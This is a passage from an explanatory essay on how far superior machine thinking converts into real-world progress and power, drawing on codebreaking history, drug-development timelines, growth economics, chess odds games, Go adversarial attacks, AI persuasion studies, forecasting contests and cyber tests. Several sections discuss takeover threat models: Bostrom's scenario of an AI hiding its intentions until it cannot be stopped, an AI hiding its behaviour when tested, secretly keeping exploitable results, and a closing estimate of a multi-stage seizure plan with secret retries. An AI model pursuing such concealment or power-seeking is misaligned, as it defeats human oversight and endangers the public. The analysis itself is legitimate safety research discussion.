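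Marian Rejewski, a Polish mathematician, made the Enigma machine's plugboard almost irrelevant with a theorem about rearrangements. German operators encrypted a three-letter key twice at the start of every message, so the first and fourth letters stood for the same letter. If one message had A first and F fourth, Rejewski wrote F after A. If another had F first and K fourth, he wrote K after F, and so on until he got back to A. The letters formed closed loops. The plugboard changed which letters were in the loops but not the loops' lengths, which depended only on the rotors. The Poles listed the loop lengths for all 105,456 rotor settings, which took over a year, and could then usually look up a day's setting within 20 minutes.

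Even this depended on more than reasoning. Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors with the help of documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. In December 1938 the Germans added two more rotors to choose from, which raised the number of possible orders from 6 to 60. The Poles knew what to do, but they had built six machines to search the settings and now needed about 60, which they could not afford. In July 1939 they gave everything they knew to Britain and France.

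Britain had the money and factories to build codebreaking machines in large numbers. Turing and his colleague Gordon Welchman designed a more powerful searching machine, the bombe, and a company that made office tabulators built more than 200 of them, each weighing about a ton. An American cash-register company built about 120 more. Turing and three colleagues still had to write to Winston Churchill in October 1941 that a staff shortage was delaying their work, and Churchill ordered his officials to give them what they needed at once. By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and its outstations. Historians disagree about how much the codebreaking shortened the war. The navy could learn a submarine's position from a decrypted message, but it still needed ships and aircraft to avoid or sink the submarine.

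### Has anyone used the mathematics of 2026?

The clearest use so far has been in cryptography. In July Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. HAWK was still a candidate for a standard, so its designers learned of the weakness before banks and governments depended on it. In November Google DeepMind researchers reported that AI agents, under human supervision, had found two weaknesses in systems that use 1,024-bit RSA keys.

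The lattice papers and the rumour about RSA also prompted calls for a quick move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. The US National Security Agency urged this on 2 December, and Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the call. Security experts had given the same advice for years with little success. The rumour probably had the most influence, even though nobody had proved the theorem it was about.

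No medicine, machine or commercial product seems to depend on any of the famous theorems yet. The Bulgarian mathematician Peter Boyvalenkov expects no direct practical effect from the Riemann proof, because everyone had long worked as if the hypothesis were true. In an interview republished by Таралеж as *Как AI може да застраши дигиталната сигурност*, he says the proof's real value will lie in its ideas, which mathematicians have yet to extract. The 722 manuscripts may contain something useful that nobody has noticed, and two months is a short time compared with the decade that MRI took.

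These results are also a poor sample of what machine mathematics could do. The companies mostly chose famous problems, which are often famous because generations of mathematicians found them beautiful or frustrating, not because an answer would be useful. A superintelligence that wanted power would choose differently, and might look for flaws in the encryption that banks use or for a way to simulate chemical reactions with less computation. The published record could also leave out the most useful results, because anyone who found a fast way to factor large numbers and meant to exploit it would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

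## How far do experiments, construction and institutions limit what thinking can achieve?

The theorem behind faster MRI scans took about a decade to reach hospitals, and the Polish codebreakers knew how to attack the improved Enigma but couldn't afford the machines. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests a general way to think about such delays. Economists call the extra output from one more worker or machine, if nothing else changes, the marginal return to labour or capital. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei applies the same idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

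### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory robots and human staff. He lists five limits on what they could achieve. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has too few measurements to choose between its many theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone may do. Finally, some things are physically impossible. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals.

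Amodei forecasts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and the discoveries could often have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene editor. Amodei concludes that biology has been short of ideas, and that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. The CRISPR example is only partly convincing, because biologists spent some of those 25 years on the experiments that established what CRISPR does.

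He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the average pace would be the same. The reason is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a cure takes five six-month experiments in a row, nobody can finish it in one year. In ten years, a large enough organisation could finish thousands of such cures by working on them at the same time.

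### The arithmetic of slow steps

Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time, and that a machine thinks s times as fast as the people it replaces. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about processors in 1967.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
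|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A ten-year project that spends half its time on thinking would still take five years if thinking were instant. If it spends 90 per cent of its time on thinking, it would take one year.

New medicines are an unfavourable case because testing and approval take years. ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, gives averages of about 31 months for the work before human trials and 95 months for the clinical phase. These figures come from a 2016 study by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, which divides the clinical phase into about 20 months for the first safety trials, 30 for trials that look for signs of a benefit, 31 for large trials, and 16 for the regulator's review. (These add up to slightly more than ASPE's rounded figure.) Other estimates are similar or longer.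 From first human trial to approval, IQVIA, a health data company, reports typical times of 7.6 years for infectious diseases and 9.2 for immune disorders, and BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, gives an average of 10.5 years.

If an AI did everything before the human trials instantly, ASPE's total would fall from 126 months to 95, and development would be only a third faster. This estimate is generous, because the first 31 months include tests on animals. If regulators also made their decisions instantly, the total would be 79 months, and development would be 1.6 times as fast as it is now.

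AI can help developers find a candidate drug quickly, but testing it in people can still take years. *Artificial intelligence integration in the drug lifecycle and in regulatory science* (2024) reports that AI tools helped the developers of a drug for scarred lungs get from choosing a target in the body to a candidate drug in about 18 months, including animal tests. Results from a trial in 71 patients took about four more years. They were encouraging, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

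### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies, calling it the theory of weak links or the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) takes this record as a reason to expect the same of AI.

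In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. It is close to zero for the wheels and engine of a car, because extra wheels can't replace a missing engine. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Cognitive work is about a third on their assumptions, and doing all of it infinitely well would add only about 19 per cent. Doing 95 per cent of everything infinitely well would multiply output by 3.6.

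These figures depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75 instead of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would more than triple output. The calculation also leaves the replaced workers idle, but many could move to nursing, building or other work that was still scarce.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, which would double the economy in under three years. Jones's fastest scenario has 13 per cent. We can't settle the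 disagreement from history, because no earlier machine could do most of the work of automating the remaining tasks.

Weak links delay harm less than they delay benefits. Jones points out that breaking one link can break a chain, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could still do great damage by attacking the financial system.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Research may also slow down because the easier discoveries come first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and their colleagues compared rates of progress with the amount of research behind them. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep income per person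 growing at a constant rate.

The philosopher David Thorstad used these findings in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue that the intelligence explosion Good predicted is unlikely. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, he says, steady progress may itself require smarter machines. He adds that slow steps and limited physical resources would hold back self-improvement.

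Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and the first doubling of their research capacity takes a year. They then have twice the capacity to work on the next doubling. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down. If each needs only one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven, and any number of doublings would fit within four years.

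Bloom's figures for chips resemble the faster case. Transistor numbers doubled about 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more effort than the last. The figures for the whole economy resemble the slower case. At 2 per cent growth, income doubles in 35 years, and research effort has to rise more than sixfold in that time. I think Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this rules out an explosion only if they get harder faster than the supply of artificial researchers grows. Nobody knows whether that is true of AI research.

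Even in the faster case, each doubling would soon have to happen within days, and nobody can build a chip factory that quickly. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before growth becomes infinite, but they say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

### Better experiments, simulations and trials

The arithmetic so far assumes the slow steps stay as they are. A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can confidently rule out speeding up or avoiding most of Amodei's bottlenecks. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, redesign them, or replace some with simulations.

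Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, that a test takes a week, and that a laboratory can run ten tests at once. Testing the samples separately could take 100 weeks. If the test also works on mixtures, the laboratory can test half the samples together, then half of those that could still be contaminated, and so on, which takes ten weeks. A cleverer plan is to give each sample a ten-digit binary number. The laboratory runs the first test on a mixture of all the samples whose first digit is 1, the second on a mixture of all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests can run at the same time, and after one week each result gives one digit of the contaminated sample's number. No plan can get the answer sooner with this test, although a superintelligence might invent a faster test.

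Simulation can replace experiments when people already understand a system well. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992 and now relies largely on computer models to check its warheads. But those models draw on measurements from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Nobody has comparable data on how the human body as a whole responds to a new type of drug.

Choosing better drugs to test could help more. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) estimates that only 6.7 per cent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, down from 7.9 per cent three years earlier. If better predictions raised this to 50 per cent, the same number of candidates would yield more than seven times as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before. The decline suggests that more knowledge and computing power don't automatically produce better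 candidates, though the data end in 2023 and reflect choices companies made years earlier.

Amodei also argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. A standard formula shows that a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drug that raises the recovery rate to 55 per cent, but only about 36 if the drug raises it to 80 per cent. However, a trial that small would probably miss a side effect that kills one patient in 1,000.

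Covid vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year, and Amodei thinks regulators should have approved them in about two months. But Pfizer had to wait nearly four months for 170 of the roughly 43,000 volunteers in its main trial to catch the disease. Researchers could have learned sooner whether the vaccine worked by deliberately infecting volunteers, but many people considered that unethical. Testing a treatment for ageing could take far longer. Amodei concedes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it by then. He hopes for a reliable measure of ageing, perhaps from a blood test, that would predict a treatment's effect on lifespan decades in advance.

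Better thinking could shorten some steps in construction but not others. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008, although the tunnel already existed. Days later, a faulty electrical connection damaged the machine and shut it down for more than a year. A superintelligence might have noticed the fault and planned the work better, but somebody would still have had to make and install thousands of tonnes of magnets. It could gain more by designing machines that build other machines. If a robot factory could build a copy of itself in a year, there could be about 1,000 factories after ten years, given enough land, metal and electricity.

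Institutions differ from the other limits because people can change the rules and a machine can break them. Amodei assumes an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people. A superintelligence with other aims wouldn't wait for permission to run a trial, but the trial would still take time because cells have to grow.

### Evidence from software and the laboratory

Faster thinking should increase output most easily in software, since programmers don't need to grow cells or pour concrete. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

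| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, close to the figure that Jones and Tonetti use. They also found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them.

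This is good evidence of a bottleneck, but it has limits. The developers chose whether to use AI, although the study found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before they started using it. A release with 20 new features counts the same as a release with two, so the figures may miss some of the improvement. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Human review may not remain a bottleneck for long if AI systems start to write code that needs less checking.

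Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices attempted a series of hands-on laboratory tasks in biology over several weeks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so the trial found no significant gain from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

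Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. An expert might gain more than a novice, because an expert can already carry out the steps an AI suggests.

### Signs that the bottlenecks are giving way

In software, the clearest sign would be releases and actual use growing as fast as the amount of code. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models could show within months whether AI can now help beginners with practical work.

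In medicine, the typical time from first human trial to approval would have to fall well below the present eight or nine years, or the share of candidates that succeed would have to rise far above 7 per cent. A change in approval times will take years to appear, because most drugs approved in 2026 entered trials before modern AI systems existed. The share of new candidates that pass phase 2 trials would give an earlier indication. Faster approvals would count only if regulators didn't have to withdraw more drugs afterwards, since a government can shorten the process by lowering its standards.

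## How much advantage does superior thinking give against opponents?

A superintelligence wouldn't need its own factories if it could get people to use theirs for it through persuasion, payment or deception. Cells would grow and concrete would set no faster, but the machine could use far more resources than it owned. Most arguments that great intelligence leads to great power therefore depend on the machine winning over or defeating people.

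### Cognitive superpowers and unforeseen defeats

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six tasks at which a superintelligence might far outdo everyone else: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic production and improving its own intelligence. He calls such skill a "cognitive superpower". A machine with one superpower might use it to get others. For example, it could steal money by hacking, buy hardware, and use the hardware to work on strategy. In Bostrom's main scenario, the machine hides its intentions while it does this and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

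Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people facing a smarter opponent usually can't foresee how they will lose. An amateur who plays Stockfish, a leading chess engine, can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. If he could predict all of the engine's moves, he could play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine Aztec soldiers seeing Spanish ships for the first time, with nothing in their experience that would lead them to expect guns.

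The chess analogy is a good answer to the claim that AI can't be dangerous because nobody can describe exactly how it would win, but it doesn't show that the AI would win. The amateur's certainty about chess comes from thousands of earlier games between people and engines, and we have no such record of contests with a superintelligence.

The Spanish conquest also involved much more than superior knowledge. The Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He took the city a year later with the help of tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed a large part of the population. The smallpox was luck, but the allies give some support to Bostrom's list, since Cortés had to persuade them to join him.

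### Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to inferring power from intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and point out that people have gained an enormous amount of it without any great change in their brains. Modern humans can alter the climate because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

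This comparison assumes the people's AI is on their side. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person with an engine can hardly improve on the engine's moves. If the same became true in politics or war, people would be only as strong as the AI systems they could trust.

They don't expect it to happen in most fields, because they think few real tasks resemble chess, where a person's slow calculation is such a handicap. In many other fields, chance causes errors that no amount of thought can remove, and they think people already do about as well as anyone could. They make two specific predictions:

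- AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They are especially confident where the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

A simple example shows what unavoidable error means. Forecasters often measure error as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, given everything forecasters could know, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. A perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is less than a twentieth lower. As with the weather,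 reducing the error further would take better information rather than better reasoning. A machine that read every local newspaper, for example, might start from a better figure than 70 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have revised either prediction. Their later guide, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI affects society, not any specific effect. The thesis could therefore survive even if both predictions failed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, argues that events have refuted, or soon will refute, Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about forecasting and persuasion.

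### How many pieces is skill worth?

In chess, we can compare skill with resources unusually exactly, because a strong player can start with fewer pieces. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side begins with 39 points besides the king. A player who starts without a queen has 30 points against 39.

The makers of Leela, a free engine that learned chess by playing against itself, have trained versions for unequal games, such as those where the engine starts without a queen. An ordinary engine assumes perfect replies, so without a queen it rates every move as losing and has little basis for choosing one that a person would find difficult. These versions allow for mistakes by a strong opponent and choose moves that lead to positions where people tend to go wrong.

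*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates how well an early version played without a knight in its first 1,800 games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports similar figures for games without a queen in the online discussion *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The table gives the rating a person would have needed for an even contest. Ratings on Lichess, a chess website, run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation.

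| Leela's missing piece | Time for each player | Rating of an equal opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | At least 5 minutes, plus 5 seconds a move | About 2,800 on Lichess, or 2,630 FIDE |
| Knight | 3 to 5 minutes, plus 2 or 3 seconds a move | About 3,000 on Lichess, or 2,700 FIDE |
| Knight | 1 minute, plus 1 second a move | Above 3,400 on Lichess, beyond any human |
| Queen, with Leela playing White | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2,767 on Lichess |
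| Queen, with Leela playing Black | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2,607 on Lichess |

A player with a FIDE rating of 2,630 is a strong grandmaster. In the one-minute games, Leela won 178, drew two and lost none against players with an average Lichess rating of 2,560. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that later, stronger versions beat grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games even when Leela starts without a rook. It also reports that a person needs to be nearly an international master, one title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz when Leela starts without a queen.

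These results partly support Yudkowsky and Soares. A side with far fewer resources can beat experts who know exactly what advantage they have and can see the entire board. But Leela's advantage shrinks when its opponents have more time, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is a large part of why machines beat people at chess. How much it shrinks is uncertain. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* warns that ratings aren't precisely comparable across time controls, because Lichess rates each one separately, and that some groups of players are too small for firm conclusions.

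Skill can't overcome every disadvantage. In chess, a player with only a king can't win, and a beginner with a king and queen who has learned the standard method can force checkmate, however intelligent that player is. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on whether a superintelligence's initial disadvantage against humanity would be like missing a knight, missing a queen or having only a king.

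### Why chess may mislead

In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and nobody else can join in. Outside chess, people who began to lose to an AI could look for allies, change the law or turn off the power. The AI would also have less practice than a chess engine. The Leela versions had played over a million games on Lichess by December 2025, and their makers could learn from every defeat. A machine that tried to seize power and failed might not get another attempt.

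Chess could also understate the machine's advantage. A chess player knows that a game is in progress and who the opponent is, but people opposing an AI might not. Employees and soldiers can also change sides, unlike chess pieces. And an AI could make more copies of itself, which would be like adding pieces during the game.

In Go, a much weaker player can beat a superhuman one. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it, yet it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around some of the program's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

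Letting KataGo think longer didn't remove the blind spot. A stronger version of the attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then trained it against the attack, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65 per cent of games against the improved program. The program was then trained on examples of that new version, but another version still won 56 per cent of games at a high search setting. People can easily handle these positions correctly.

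A superintelligence might have similar weaknesses, and people might exploit them. But Wang's team found this one by training a program against a copy of KataGo that they controlled and that didn't learn between games. People could do the same with a superintelligence only while they controlled a copy of it, and only if it didn't recognise the test and hide its real behaviour. People also have many blind spots, which confidence tricksters exploit, and a machine with many human conversations to learn from could search for them in the same way.

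### AI against champion debaters

Researchers now have better measurements of social manipulation than of any other superpower. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

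The 56 human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The second row of the table refers to the best tenth of 1,154 people in an earlier persuasion tournament.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
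| Best performers in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance. Among participants who at first opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of people.

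Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

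In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like speed superintelligence than quality superintelligence. A human debater could have written what the AI wrote, but the AI produced many more words in the time available. Reading speed seems to limit this advantage, because an ordinary reader needs more than a minute to read 294 words. A faster machine couldn't deliver much more to one person in the same 14 minutes, though it could talk to millions of people at once.

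In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

The effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

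None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy and often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. Nobody has shown that an AI is better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to hand over their savings, or better than a spy at getting an engineer to disable a safety system.

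The results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. The AI had about one and a half times the debaters' effect, when it should have had little room to do better if trained people were already near the limit of persuasion. Speed also mattered in an ordinary conversation, where one would hardly expect fast calculation to help. But the participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers. Most people can stop reading, and they may listen more to a friend than to a stream of accurate-looking facts.

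### The Metaculus Cup

Forecasting is a closer test, because Narayanan and Kapoor named elections and similar events. The website Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems predict the answers to about 50 questions. In spring 2026, humans came first and second, and an AI came third. In July, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup.

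A bot won a seasonal Cup for the first time on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while humans came third and fourth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places earlier in the same Cup. Its author works with an AI forecasting company but says that such tournaments are more like exhibition results than stringent comparisons. With only fifty questions, luck could also have had a large effect on the rankings.

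In a separate Metaculus contest, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 per cent of the time, so the result is effectively a tie. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but the bots are catching up with the professionals. They trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. The prediction will fail if the bots keep improving at anything like the recent rate. If they instead stay level with the best people for the next few years, that will be good evidence that forecasting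 has a ceiling near human ability.

Even a small advantage in forecasting can make money when a machine can use it hundreds of times a week. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of a forecasting AI turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Some of this may be luck, since developers who lose money are less likely to get news coverage. The same growth over another seven months would have made more than $100 billion, but winnings are limited by how much other people are willing to bet. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the result because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

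### Cyber tests

Hacking is the superpower that depends least on slow physical work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2025 that AI systems completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first system able to complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. The length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 the newest systems were ahead of that trend.

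These tests measure skill under controlled conditions, usually without a security team trying to stop the intruder. Still, in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI systems had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests.

In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can do harm without going through companies' slow process of adopting new technology. They think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same ability. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses first, and they have access to their own systems. But they have to protect everything, while an attacker may need only one way in. If each of 100 computers independently has a 99 per cent chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is only 37 per cent. If each computer's chance rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all are secure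 rises to 90 per cent, so a moderate improvement in defence could matter a great deal.

### From separate advantages to power

By late 2026, researchers had measured a clear AI advantage over experts in short text conversations, an enormous one in chess, and a tie in forecasting. They had also measured fast improvement in cyber tasks, but not how AI would do against a determined national defence. Nobody has measured how well an AI can carry out a strategy for months against people who know about it and respond. Bostrom's scenario depends most on this ability, and estimates of it are extrapolations from shorter and simpler contests.

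It is hard to predict from single abilities whether a machine could gain power, because a plan to do so would combine several of them. Suppose that a plan has five stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, and that one failure ends it. The whole plan then has a 33 per cent chance of success. If the machine can secretly retry each failed stage once, with the same odds, each stage succeeds 96 per cent of the time and the whole plan 82 per cent. Cutting the chance of success per attempt from 80 to 70 per cent would still leave a plan with retries a 62 per cent chance. In this example, people would be better protected by noticing the first failed attempt, which would keep the plan's chance at 33 per cent.
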